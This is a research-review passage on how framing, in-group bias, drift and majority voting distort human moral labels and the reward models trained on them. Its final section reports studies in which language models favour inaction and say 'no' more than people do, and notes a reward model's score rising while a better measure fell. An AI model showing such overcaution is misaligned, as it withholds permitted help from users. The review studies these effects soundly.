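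Awad and colleagues infer from the constant order of the three trolley cases that it comes from basic mental processes and not from cultural norms. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that they offer no evidence for that step. For labels, the direction of a bias matters more than its cause. If people everywhere are biased in the same direction, recruiting raters from more countries will not remove the bias. If countries differ, the average depends on how many raters come from each. Acceptance of the footbridge sacrifice averages 51%, so a panel's majority could go either way depending on which countries its raters come from.

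### Who took part

People took part in the Moral Machine because they had heard of it, not because they were randomly sampled, and Awad and colleagues concede that their sample may not match any country's population. Rahwan (2018) reports in the project's *Reporting Summary* that 586,000 participants gave demographic details, and 27% of them were women. Of the about 20,000 people who judged the trolley cases and answered similar questions, three-quarters were men, three-quarters were under 32, and 73% had been to college. People born after 1990 accept the footbridge sacrifice more often than earlier generations did, so a more typical sample would probably have accepted it less than 51% of the time.

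Bago's team excluded 81% of participants from the main analysis, most often because they already knew such dilemmas. Personal force still affected judgments when the team included everyone. But most participants were young and educated, and all had internet access. Evidence from people unlike them is scarce. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes one study in which indigenous people from a remote valley in Papua had a weaker preference than Canadians for sacrificing one person to save more.

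Romano's sample is the best of the four. A polling company recruited from a panel of more than 10 million people and balanced the sample by age, gender and income, so it represents more than the visitors to a popular website. It still leaves out people who are not online or would not join a panel, and only 24% of the participants in Pakistan were women. The finding that compatriots receive more is therefore well supported for people who answer online surveys, a group that also includes many of the raters developers recruit.

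### A common tendency with a different target for each rater

Favouritism makes Kenyan and Swedish raters more lenient towards people from their own country. This tendency is about equally common in both countries, but whether it biases a label depends on how many raters come from each. Valence framing instead pushes everyone who reads a text towards the same answer. If the word "kill" makes a Kenyan rater harsher towards the bystander at the lever, it probably makes a Swedish rater harsher too.

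Suppose a pool contains raters from two groups, A and B. In line with the games, each rater adds one point to the rating of an act committed by a member of their own group and does not lower the ratings of outsiders. The table shows the change in the average rating.

| Raters from A and B | Act by a member of A | Same act by a member of B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
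| 80% and 20% | +0.8 | +0.2 | 0.6 |
| 100% and 0% | +1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

If p is the share of raters from A, the gap is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. As with any shared bias, adding raters from the same pool does not shrink the gap, and a developer might become increasingly confident that the act is worse when members of B do it.

The one-point gap is an invented figure, not an estimate from the games. If the effects in the games carried over to ratings with a standard deviation of 2, the gap in a pool of raters from one group would be about 0.4 of a point based on the dictator game and 0.8 based on social dilemmas.

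The even split removes the gap between A and B, but both acts still receive half a point more than they deserve. If the dataset also contains an act by a member of group C, which has no raters in the pool, that act scores half a point lower than the same act by a member of A or B. Including more groups in the pool reduces this problem. In a panel with equal numbers from 42 countries, an act by someone from any of those countries gains only 1/42 of a point over the same act by someone from a country outside the panel.

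An even split also removes the gap only if the two groups favour themselves equally. If raters from A add one point for their own group and raters from B add half a point, an even pool still has a gap of 0.25, and the gap closes only when two-thirds of the raters come from B. A developer with an 80–20 pool can instead weight each rater from B four times as heavily as each rater from A. That closes the gap in the table, but the 100 raters then give only as much precision as 64 equally weighted raters. Weighting cannot correct a pool that has no raters from B.

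Balancing a pool on one trait can also leave it unbalanced on others. A pool with equal numbers of Kenyans and Swedes may still consist mostly of young graduates, who could favour young graduates. Delphi, described earlier, predicts the judgments of people in the United States, so its pool belongs in the bottom row of the table for nationality, whatever its mixture of ages or religions. Romano and colleagues found a d of 0.23 for the United States, almost the same as the average across countries. A gap in labels from US raters is therefore plausible for stories that name a nationality, though this result doesn't measure it.

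### Groups to which every rater belongs

Every rater a developer could recruit is human and alive at the time of the survey, and nearly all are adults. For these groups p is always 1 or close to it, so if raters favour their own group, all or nearly all of the gap remains in every possible pool.

Animals are the best-studied case. Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021), in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, asked 622 people, adults and children aged five to nine, whom to save in dilemmas that set varying numbers of humans against varying numbers of dogs or pigs. Almost all adults chose to save one human over even 100 dogs or pigs. Children often saved several dogs over one human, and many valued a dog's life as much as a human's. They valued pigs less, but most still saved ten pigs over one human.

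*Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age* reports that Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues (2024) replicated the finding in Poland. It also describes a British study in which children aged nine to eleven, compared with adults, thought people should treat pigs better. A panel of adults would label these dilemmas almost unanimously, but a panel of young children would give different labels. Both panels are entirely human, so belonging to the favoured group does not by itself determine how strongly a rater favours it.

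The difference between ages may arise because adults have learned a prejudice, or because children do not yet understand what a human being loses by dying. *The developmental origins of moral concern* found that children become less willing to deny some beings any moral concern as they grow older, so younger children are not simply more inclusive. Wilks and colleagues, quoted by the Association for Psychological Science, caution that such a strong priority for humans might be less common where more people are vegetarians.

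Differences in mental capacities, such as the ability to make plans, explain only part of adults' preference for humans over animals. That part could be defended as unbiased, on the grounds that a human's death and a pig's death deserve different ratings when their capacities differ. But *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* reviews studies in which people gave humans more moral protection even when the animals had greater cognitive capacities, or when the humans could no longer suffer. The comparison that exposes framing effects cannot settle whether the rest of the preference is a bias, because it is disputed whether a human and an animal with the same capacities deserve the same rating.

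Raters do not always favour the group they all belong to. Visitors to the Moral Machine, including the older ones, preferred to spare the young. Adults seem to favour children over themselves when lives are at stake. They may be less generous about a child's freedom, for example when judging a father who reads his fifteen-year-old's messages, and a panel without fifteen-year-olds has no ratings from them to offset this in the average.

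People who do not exist yet cannot join a panel of raters. Suppose a town stores toxic waste in casks that will leak in 150 years, to avoid raising this year's taxes. Any rater could have been one of the taxpayers, but not one of the people who will drink the water. If living raters favour the living, no choice of raters will correct that bias.

### When it is right to favour one's own

Whether these gaps are errors depends on whether partiality is permissible, and there is a strong case that it is in some relationships. A father who tossed a coin to decide whether to pull his own daughter or a stranger's from a river would have failed her. Part of being someone's parent or friend is doing more for them than for others. Partiality may also benefit everyone, since a child is probably safer when particular adults must look after them than when everyone is equally responsible. Compatriots have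 a weaker tie, but they pay for the same schools and obey the same laws, and may owe each other something for that.

These arguments concern what people may do for those close to them. They do not support judging the same wrong more mildly when an insider commits it. A Swede may have reason to pay for other Swedes' hospitals, but a Swede who lies about a car's brakes does as much wrong as a Kenyan who tells the same lie. So partiality can justify some of what players do in the games, but very little of the gap in the table.

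Each defence of partiality relies on a tie between the person who acts and the person who benefits, but a system that answers questions for everyone has no children or compatriots. If it learned from Swedish raters that harm to a Swede is worse, it would apply that preference when advising a Kenyan who doesn't share the raters' ties. It can still learn that any parent may put their own child first, because a rater can approve of that for parents in every country. To find out whether raters favour their own group or approve of partiality in general, a developer can give different raters the same story with the nationalities swapped. Raters who approve of partiality in general will approve of both versions.

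Many people seem to want impartial machines. In another experiment by Bigman and Gray, 993 Americans chose between two self-driving cars. One considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk, and the other also considered who those people were, such as their age, gender and status. Of the participants, 89.9% chose the first car.

The objection does not apply to every system, because some legitimately serve a particular group. A city's housing office may give priority to residents, and software that helps the office would have to do the same. But that priority comes from the office's duties, which its officials can state and defend, rather than from the raters, who may live somewhere else.

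Whether a system for everyone should also be impartial between species is harder to settle, because people disagree about whether "everyone" includes animals. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1975 that preferring humans merely because they are human is a prejudice like racism or sexism. Someone who disagrees can compare humanity to a family, whose members may put each other first. A machine does not belong to that family, but it could be said to act on the family's behalf, as a lawyer acts for a client. A lawyer may press a client's interests without believing that the other side's matter less, so even on this view the system could put human interests first when it acts and still judge accurately how bad an act is for a pig. A label that combines the priority for humans with the harm to the pig depends on a moral premise about animals, and the developer has to state that premise openly,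 as Jiang and colleagues did when they assumed that all people have equal rights.

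## Repeated tests of the same people: who carries the bias

In the example with raters from groups A and B, every rater added exactly one point for their own group. Real raters differ in how strongly a bias affects them, and a comparison between two groups of readers hides those differences. Suppose 40% of one group approve of an act after reading one description, and 60% of another group approve after reading a second description. It is tempting to conclude that the wording sways one person in five. But the same two percentages can come from very different populations:

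| How a person would answer | If nobody shifts back | If some shift back |
|---|---|---|
| Approves under both descriptions | 40% | 15% |
| Approves only under the second | 20% | 45% |
| Approves only under the first | 0% | 25% |
| Approves under neither | 40% | 15% |
| Total approval, first description | 40% | 40% |
| Total approval, second description | 60% | 60% |

Suppose 40% of people who read one description of an act approve of it, and 60% of people who read another description do. If the second description moves people only towards approval, 20% of people would change their verdict between the two. If it moves 45% towards approval and 25% away from it, 70% would. Because each person reads only one description, a larger experiment of the same kind would measure the 40% and the 60% more precisely but would not show which of these cases is true.

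The two percentages do limit how many people can change their answers. At least 20% must change, the difference between the percentages. At most, everybody does, with 60% approving only under the second description and 40% only under the first. The limits are closer together when opinion is lopsided. In Haidt and Baron's experiment on the sale of a defective car, 88% of people thought it worse to deceive a friend than a stranger when they read the stranger version first, and 66% did when they read the friend version first. Between 22% and 46% of people would therefore have answered differently in the other order.

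A crowd's label depends only on the net shift among its raters. In both populations in the table, about 98 times in 100, a majority of 101 raters condemns the act under the first description, and equally often a majority approves of it under the second. A bias can therefore survive averaging when most raters are immune to it, or even when a quarter of all raters move the opposite way.

### Giving the same people both versions

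Only a within-subjects test can show how many individuals change their judgments. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that between-subjects experiments alone can neither measure the extent of framing effects accurately nor settle whether moral judgments are reliable. They tested four types of framing effect within subjects and concluded that the results strengthen the evidence that some moral judgments are unreliable.

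Such tests are scarce. Of the 109 articles in the meta-analysis by McDonald and colleagues, only 19 contributed within-subjects results. Their average effect was 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.89. That looks larger than the between-subjects average of 0.50, but the two numbers have different units. A between-subjects d divides the average shift by the standard deviation of people's ratings. A within-subjects d divides it by the standard deviation of each person's change. If r is the correlation between people's ratings of the two versions, and the ratings are equally spread out under both, then

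within-subjects d = between-subjects d / √(2(1 − r))

The within-subjects and between-subjects d are equal when the correlation between people's scores on the two versions is 0.5. For the same shift in the average, the within-subjects d grows as people keep a more similar rank order across the two versions. A within-subjects d of 0.67 corresponds to a between-subjects d of about 0.55 if the correlation is 0.66, and 0.30 if it is 0.9. The within-subjects results also differ more from one another. McDonald and colleagues estimate the variance of the underlying effects at 0.22, so 95% of them would fall between about −0.25 and 1.6.

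A developer might prefer this design because it needs fewer people. By the same formula, with a correlation of 0.66, 100 people who judge both versions measure the shift as precisely as about 590 people who judge one version each. But the first answer can influence the second. A person who recognises the reworded story may repeat the earlier rating to look consistent, and the test then understates the effect on raters who see only one version.

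Even so, people often contradict themselves. In the main experiment of *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 people judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a 6-point scale. They gave the two cases in a pair different ratings 62% of the time. The average gap, including pairs rated the same, was about one point out of a possible five.

The participants then judged the cases again. Among people who saw them one at a time, as before, 38% of the inconsistent pairs became fully consistent and 37% did not change. When both cases appeared on one screen, 52% became consistent. Inconsistency on a pair is therefore partly temporary rather than a fixed trait of the rater. People who openly recognised an inconsistency were more likely to reduce it, but some left it unchanged, and some people removed an inconsistency they had not recognised.

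A consistent pair of answers can still be wrong. Someone who first answers 2 and 5 can become consistent by answering 2 twice or 5 twice, and if everyone settles on the answer that the slanted version suggested, the crowd's answers become more consistent but more biased. People also recognise inconsistency in other people's moral judgments more readily than in their own. Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025, *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others’ moral judgments than their own?*) found this in two preregistered experiments with 814 and 1,623 people, both representative of the UK population.

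Showing two acts together can also change which of them people think is worse. Sager's *Moral preference reversals* reports this for dilemmas about killing one person to save others. When people rated each act separately, directly killing one person to save many seemed worse than indirectly killing one to save a few. When they judged the two side by side, the indirect killing seemed worse. The reversal also appeared in within-subjects tests. The six studies had 719 participants in all. Neither way of asking is neutral, so a rater who gives the same answer twice under one may still rank the acts differently under the other.

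Some changes between versions are reasonable. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, 1,745 people judged two versions of a war dilemma that differed in whether those involved were willing. Willingness to be put at risk is arguably morally relevant, so a person whose verdict changes with it is not necessarily making a mistake. Each person judged 21 scenarios per version, with different numbers of civilians sacrificed and soldiers saved, which helps identify random answers. A rater who answers at random will contradict themselves within a version, whereas one who weighs lives differently in the two versions should be consistent within each.

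### The same text a week later

People also change their answers when the dilemma stays the same, so any count of people who respond to a frame includes some who would have changed their answers anyway. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, measured how often this happens. They recruited people online, nearly all in the UK, and 288 completed two sessions six to eight days apart. In both sessions, participants read six dilemmas in which a character could sacrifice one person to save five, and said on a 7-point scale whether the character should do it. Each participant saw the dilemmas in the same order both times, so a change of order cannot explain changes in their answers. The researchers changed only the characters' names, to make the stories harder to recognise.

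When retested, participants gave a different rating 49% of the time, and the average change was almost two points. In 14% of cases, the rating crossed the neutral midpoint, reversing the participant's judgment about whether the agent should act. In another 11%, it moved onto or off the midpoint. Crossings were least common in a dilemma about organ transplants (8%) and most common in one involving gas (20%).

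If ratings of an identical text change about half the time, as these figures suggest, much of the 62% of inconsistent pairs may have nothing to do with how the cases were presented. The scales and the cases differ, though, and people's ratings probably change less within one session than over a week.

Subtracting the ordinary rate of change from the rate under two frames can understate the effect of the wording. Suppose 1,000 people judge the same text twice, and 70 cross the midpoint towards approval while 70 cross it the other way. If the second text has a favourable wording instead, suppose 110 cross towards approval and 50 cross away from it. The number of people who changed rises from 140 to 160, so subtraction gives an effect of 20 people. But the number who approve rises by 60, because the wording pushed 40 more people towards approval and kept 20 from drifting away. Only the difference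 between the numbers crossing in each direction includes both effects.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked whether people had changed their minds for a reason, such as further thought or a conversation, in which case the new judgment should last. When 241 of the participants judged the dilemmas a third time, another week later, those who had changed a rating before had about three times the odds of changing it again. This is weaker evidence against reasoned change than it seems, because a second change may be a return to the first answer or a further step in the same direction. But the participants' own reports also suggest that most changes were not made for such reasons. Nearly half had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them between sessions, but the people who said this had changed their minds accounted for only about a sixth of the changed ratings.

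Judgments of dilemmas do not seem unusually unstable, even though dilemmas set one moral concern against another. The correlation between the first two sessions, 0.66, is in the usual range for other moral questionnaires. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren compared dilemmas with two questionnaires made up of moral statements and found similar stability for all three. These results do not measure how stable people's verdicts are on clear everyday cases, such as those in ETHICS. In a clear case most raters start far from the midpoint, so a drift of two points will seldom change their verdict.

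Drift is as serious a fault in one person's judgment as a framing effect. If a person condemns an act on Monday and approves of it the next Monday, having learned nothing new, one of the two judgments is wrong. But drift does little harm to a crowd's average, because it is part of the personal deviation e, and its effect shrinks as raters are added, as long as their moods and memories vary independently. If the ratings of a case have a variance of 4 and a correlation of 0.66 over time, about 2.6 of the variance comes from lasting differences between raters and 1.4 from temporary fluctuation. Averaging ten ratings from the same person would reduce only the fluctuation and leave a variance of about 2.8, while averaging one rating from each of ten people would reduce both and leave 0.4.

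Chew and colleagues describe one standard under which developers reject any label that its rater later disagrees with. A developer who applied it would therefore discard many labels because of drift, which averaging reduces anyway.

### Whether some people carry more of the bias

Demaree-Cotton points out that a bias could determine 20% of verdicts in two ways. Everyone might have a 20% chance of being swayed on each occasion, or a fifth of people might be swayed every time and the rest never. She suspects that the real pattern is somewhere in between, but she bases this on research about preferences, because the experiments on moral intuitions had not distinguished the two possibilities.

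A bias can shift the crowd's average on a single case by the same amount whether a fixed fifth of raters are susceptible or everyone is susceptible now and then. If it is a fixed fifth, a developer could give every rater a few pairs of matched cases, identify the susceptible people, and give their labels less weight. If it is everyone, no such group exists, and excluding the people who failed the test would mostly remove raters who happened to show the bias during the test.

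The study of drift shows how to tell whether a bias is concentrated in some people or spread evenly. If every participant had the same 14% chance of crossing the midpoint on each of the six dilemmas, 40% of people would never have crossed it, 40% would have done so once, 16% twice and 4% more often. The actual shares were 46%, 33%, 16% and about 5%. Drift was therefore spread almost as evenly as expected by chance, with only slightly more people who were very stable or very unstable. Framing effects may be spread differently, but the same comparison would work for them. It requires several pairs of cases per person, because a single pair can't show whether a rater is susceptible or changed their answer by chance.

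McDonald and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear how personality, cognitive ability and demographic factors affect a person's susceptibility to moral framing. They planned to compare men and women but dropped the comparison because the studies behind 39% of their results did not report how many participants were of each sex. It is also unclear whether people who respond strongly to valence framing also respond strongly to order.

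A common guess is that reflective people are more stable. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested it for drift with three measures: a scale of open-minded thinking, a scale of how much people enjoy hard thinking, and a set of arithmetic problems with tempting wrong answers. None of the three predicted whether a rating changed. Two of them weakly predicted larger revisions, but in opposite directions. People who enjoy hard thinking revised slightly more often, and people who did well on the arithmetic problems slightly less often. The scale of enjoyment was not very reliable in this sample, and the test concerned changes over time and not responses to a frame. It still gives a developer no ground for selecting raters by their score on a reasoning test in the hope of removing a bias. Numeracy and age are no better as filters until a large study has tested them with matched moral cases. (Training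 in moral philosophy is a separate question.)

### From one laboratory to another

Results in a meta-analysis vary partly because the studies test different people and partly because they use different materials, such as a disease in one and a trolley in another. A multi-site replication removes the second source of variation by having many laboratories run the same experiment. *Ok Google*, a paper on running experiments through voice assistants, describes two well-known contrasts that Many Labs 2, a project of this kind, repeated. In the first original experiment, 68% of people would go to another branch of a shop to save $5 on a cheap item, but only 29% would do so to save $5 on an expensive one. In the second, 89% of people accepted redirecting a train, but only 11% accepted pushing a man in front of it. Both contrasts held among participants in the United States and in the international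 sample.

This supports the idea that the direction of such contrasts does not depend on a particular laboratory, but it is weaker evidence about their size. Neither contrast is strictly a framing effect on a moral verdict, since the first is not moral and the second changes what the agent does. According to the Experimental Philosophy Blog, research on framing still looks very solid, while research on priming, which claimed that subtle cues change people's behaviour, has had spectacular replication failures.

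Results from small samples will vary between laboratories even if the effect is the same everywhere. With 50 people reading each version, the measured d has a standard error of about 0.2. If the true effect were 0.22, the lower estimate from the meta-analysis, 95% of laboratories would report a figure between about −0.2 and 0.6, and some would find that the wording had the opposite effect. A developer who tests a pair of descriptions on 100 raters therefore learns very little from finding no effect. With 1,000 raters per version, the standard error falls to about 0.045, which is small enough to detect an effect of 0.22.

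### How much instability discredits a judgment

Philosophers have argued over these results because they bear on moral intuitionism, the view that people can be justified in some moral beliefs without inferring them from anything else. Sinnott-Armstrong argues against this view. He says that moral intuitions are not justified without support from inference if they form in circumstances that make them unreliable and people ought to know this. He concludes that moral intuitions need such support in many circumstances, because framing effects make them unreliable there and people ought to know it.

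Demaree-Cotton accepts the first step but disputes the next two, because Sinnott-Armstrong had not shown how likely a frame is to determine a verdict. She estimated this by subtracting the percentage who gave a verdict under one frame from the percentage who gave it under the other. In her invented example, 90% and 20% give a difference of 70%. Across the 30 or so significant effects in her review, the share of people who would have given the same verdict under either frame ranged from 60% to 96% and averaged 80%. Sinnott-Armstrong had treated 55% as clearly too low, but she thinks 80% may be enough for an initial justification that further evidence could overturn.

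Four of the values were below 70%, but she discounts them. Three came from the small experiment by Wiegmann and colleagues, and the fourth came from a test that changed the agent from "Jim" to "you".

McDonald and colleagues argue that the difference between two groups is not the probability that a randomly chosen person's judgment depends on the frame, and that subtracting hides differences between people and between kinds of judgment. As shown earlier, the subtraction gives the smallest share of people who could have changed their answer, so the 80% is an average of the highest possible stability values. For the least stable verdict in her review, where 32% condemned the action in one order and 72% in the other, the share who would have given the same answer in both orders could be between 4% and 60%.

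Her figure would be right if a frame pushed everyone it affected in the same direction. That is plausible for some frames, since it is hard to see why the word "kill" would make anyone more willing to approve. It is less plausible for the order of cases, because one person may treat an earlier case as a precedent and another may treat it as a contrast. Only repeated tests of the same people can show whether the effects run in one direction, and those tests have to allow for drift in people's answers.

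Demaree-Cotton also worries about several frames acting at once. If three independent influences each determined 20% of verdicts, only about half of all verdicts (0.8³) would be free of all three. She says nobody had studied how frames combine. More than six years after her paper first appeared online, McDonald and colleagues still list the question as open.

In *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (2019), McDonald, Yin and colleagues reply to a similar defence by the philosopher Joshua May, who holds that framing affects only a minority of moral judgments, and those only slightly. They criticise his estimates and argue that framing would be a problem even if the estimates were correct. One reason, given in the later meta-analysis, is that the acceptable rate of error depends on what is at stake. A rate that is acceptable in a hypothetical story may be unacceptable when a mistake would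 break up a family. Sinnott-Armstrong co-authored that meta-analysis and wrote the 2021 and 2022 studies with Rehren, so much of this evidence comes from one party to the dispute. The figures don't depend on his philosophical conclusion, but independent repeated tests would be useful.

Both sides are asking whether a person may trust their own intuition. A label that combines many people's verdicts is more fragile, as the earlier example of a 55–45 split showed, and the swayed verdicts are not spread evenly through the data. In the example at the start of this section, if nobody shifted in the opposite direction, the wording produced 20 of the 60 approving verdicts under the second description and none of the disapproving ones. Majority rule then picks approval, the side with all the swayed verdicts.

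Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, argues that counting changed verdicts misses part of the problem. Even if framing seldom changes which intuition people have, it can change how strong the intuition is, and he thinks this alone is a problem for moral philosophy. A majority label does not record strength, so a developer who uses one may assume that such changes don't matter.

Wording effects matter when raters compare acts, even if they are too small to reverse a verdict. Suppose raters score breaking a promise 7 on a 9-point scale of wrongness, and reading a colleague's letters 8 when the text says "spied on" and 6 when it says "looked through". Nearly every rater calls both acts wrong under either wording, so a test that counted reversed verdicts would find no framing effect. But when asked which act is worse, most raters choose the letters under the first wording and the broken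 promise under the second, so a reward model trained on the comparison learns a ranking that depends on the wording.

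## Tests of models trained on human judgments

A reward model learns from raters' choices between answers, so its training data contain any bias that most raters share. Whether that bias affects a chatbot's behaviour depends on how the reward model learns to score answers from those choices, and on how the chatbot is trained on the scores.

### How a lean among raters becomes a bonus

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things that people have compared in pairs. It gives each answer y a score r(y). The probability that a rater prefers y to another answer y′ is then

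P(y over y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′))

where σ again converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and the higher score wins more often as the gap widens. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

Now suppose the raters compare pieces of advice for someone facing a dilemma, and they lean slightly towards answers that advise leaving things as they are. Whenever y has this feature and y′ does not, the lean adds a constant, β:

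P(y over y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′) + β)

Adding β to the score of every answer that advises inaction reproduces these choices exactly. If both answers advise inaction, the bonuses cancel, as they should, because the bias favours neither. A developer who has only the comparisons therefore can't tell the bonus from a real difference in quality.

In a numerical example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), a fifth of the judgments come from raters who are 15 percentage points more likely than usual to choose one type of answer, and the other raters are unaffected. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a chatbot on a reward model's scores.) This moves the split between two equally good answers from 50–50 to 53–47, which corresponds to a reward bonus of log(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. The same three-point shift needs a larger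 bonus when one answer is already a clear favourite. For example, moving from 90% to 93% takes a bonus of 0.39.

Chance variation can hide a bonus of 0.12 in a small dataset. The standard error of the estimated bonus is 0.2 with 100 comparisons of equally good answers and 0.02 with 10,000. Collecting more comparisons only reduces the chance variation that might have kept the reward model from learning the bonus.

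When developers train the chatbot on these scores, they also apply a penalty, of strength λ, for moving away from its earlier behaviour. For the best possible trade-off between score and penalty,

log-odds of y over y′ after training = log-odds before training + (r(y) − r(y′))/λ

A bonus of 0.12 therefore adds 0.12/λ to the log-odds. The table shows the results for a chatbot that, before training, was equally likely to give either of two equally good pieces of advice.

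| Penalty strength λ | Advises leaving things as they are | Advises a change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 77% | 23% |
| 0.03 | 98% | 2% |

When the penalty weight λ is 1, the chatbot's advice splits in the same proportion as the raters' preferences. When the penalty is weak, the chatbot gives nearly every user the advice that only 53 of 100 raters preferred. Real training stops short of the best possible trade-off, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say the size of the effect in real systems has yet to be measured. They also cite experiments by Gao and colleagues in which the reward model's score kept rising after the score from a larger, more trustworthy reward model had started to fall.

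Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that raters who work for long periods under distressing conditions come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. Moods that pushed raters in different directions would cancel in the average, but a lean towards comforting answers would remain even if each rater acquired it independently. Raters employed by the same contractor also share schedules and material, so their moods may change together. Strain has been documented mainly in content moderation, and its effect on preference labels is so far a hypothesis. In their example, 1,000 raters who work in teams of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each team, are equivalent to about 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the three-point shift harder to measure but does not change its size.

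### Majority labels and a model's confidence

A model that sorts acts into "wrong" and "not wrong" learns from a target q for each act. If p is the probability the model assigns to "wrong", training minimises

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is smallest when p equals q. When the target is the share of raters who condemn the act, the model learns that share. When the target is the majority label, q is always 0 or 1, and the model learns how often the majority condemns acts of that kind.

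Suppose a developer collects labels on many similar acts, and 55% of the raters label each one "wrong". The table shows the probability that a well-fitted model would assign to "wrong" for a new act of the same kind.

| Raters per act | Model trained on vote shares | Model trained on majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 57% |
| 25 | 55% | 69% |
| 101 | 55% | 84% |
| 1,001 | 55% | 99.9% |

The pool's opinion is the same in every row, but the model trained on majority labels becomes more confident as the developer adds raters. If a slanted description caused the 55%, and a neutral one would have produced 45%, the slant raises the prediction of the model trained on vote shares by 10 points. With 101 raters per act, it raises the prediction of the model trained on majority labels from 16% to 84%. Training on vote shares prevents this overconfidence but does not remove the 10 points of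 bias.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) tested how majority labels affect a model's confidence, using HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The team trained one model on majority labels and another on vote shares. A third model had a separate output for each of 106 raters, and its answer was the average of those outputs.

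All three models agreed with the majority label on about 69% of the test posts, including about 80% of those where the raters were unanimous but only 55% to 58% of the rest. The models differed in their confidence when wrong. On posts where the raters had split between "hate speech" and "offensive", average confidence in wrong answers was 0.71 for the model trained on majority labels, 0.65 for the one trained on vote shares, and 0.50 for the one with separate outputs. Guessing at random among three labels would give a confidence of 0.33.

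On disputed posts that the majority had called offensive, the third model agreed with the majority only 25% of the time, against 45% for the model trained on majority labels. But an answer counted as wrong if it differed from the label that most of the three raters chose, so some of the wrong answers matched the dissenting rater. Raters who disagreed had often marked the same words as their reason, which suggests that they had different standards for what is offensive and had not simply misread the post. With three raters per post, the experiment can't show whether the majority shared a bias. Muhumuza and colleagues also did not test reward models, and they call the extension to RLHF a hypothesis.

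### Labels corrupted on purpose

Researchers can compare bias with noise directly by adding each to clean labels. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) did this with simulated raters in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*. They told a language model to rate chatbot answers from 0 to 10 as 14 different characters, such as a child, a professor and a chief executive. They then trained a small model to predict these ratings from the scores of ten automatic judges, each assessing one quality, such as truthfulness or clarity.

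With clean ratings, the predictions explained about 57% of the variation. The team then replaced a growing fraction of the characters with corrupted versions. Some consistently rated up to 2 points too high or too low, some added random errors of about 3 points, and some squeezed all their ratings into the range from 2 to 8. With random errors in 30% of the characters, the predictions still explained more than half of the variation. Systematic shifts and squeezed scales reduced this share more, and with half of the characters corrupted, the predictions explained less than 40%.

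The random errors were larger but did less harm, as expected from the arithmetic of averaging. However, the simulated raters are a weak substitute for people, because one language model played all 14 characters and its own biases may have affected the "clean" ratings. In another test, the team trained the small model on the average of the 14 characters' ratings instead of one character's rating per answer, and the explained share rose to nearly 70%. Averaged labels are easier to predict because they contain less noise, but a developer could mistake this for evidence that they are closer to the truth.

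Neither of these experiments trained a model on moral labels gathered under one description and tested it under another. They support the arithmetic of bias and confidence, but they do not show how much of a human framing effect a model would learn.

### Doing nothing and saying "no"

Omission bias is the tendency to judge a harmful act as worse than an equally harmful failure to act. Someone with this bias may think it worse to give a colleague bad directions than to stay silent while he drives the wrong way, even if both choices make him miss his mother's funeral. Psychologists have documented it in people since about 1990.

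*OMIT the Action* (2026) tests models from several companies for omission bias, which it treats as a moral form of the framing effect. That classification depends on a disputed moral view. Many philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and on their view a preference for inaction is correct in some cases. The preference is easier to criticise when it is much stronger in a model than in the people whose judgments the model is meant to reflect.

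Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) looked for this difference in four studies, reported in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. In the first, 285 people from a representative sample in the United States and several language models answered the same 22 dilemmas. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. The researchers asked the models either to give advice or to answer as a person would. Thirteen dilemmas set a moral rule against the greater good, such as a decision about assisted suicide. The other nine set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water during a drought.

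In the 13 moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction, and they did so more than people did. Dolan reports that this happened whether or not acting broke a moral rule. A model that strictly followed rules would also refuse to act in many dilemmas, but it should not prefer inaction when acting breaks no rule.

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the size of the effect for questions about helping others, such as whether to leave a hated job that benefits many people. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also did so when it required action, but they chose it 99.25% of the time when it required none.

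Cheung and colleagues also found that the models were more altruistic than people in the problems about groups. If the figures from 404 Media apply to these problems, the models were more altruistic only when the altruistic choice was to do nothing.

A test that asks only "Should I do this?" cannot distinguish omission bias, a preference for inaction, from a preference for the word "no". In their second study, which was preregistered and had 474 participants, Cheung and colleagues therefore varied the wording of the question while keeping the possible acts the same. Suppose a model answers "no" to 80% of questions of the form "Should I do X?" and to 60% of questions of the form "Should I refrain from X?" It recommends inaction 80% of the time under the first wording and 40% under the second. On average, it recommends inaction 60% of the time and answers "no" 70% of the time, so it leans towards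 inaction and, more strongly, towards "no".

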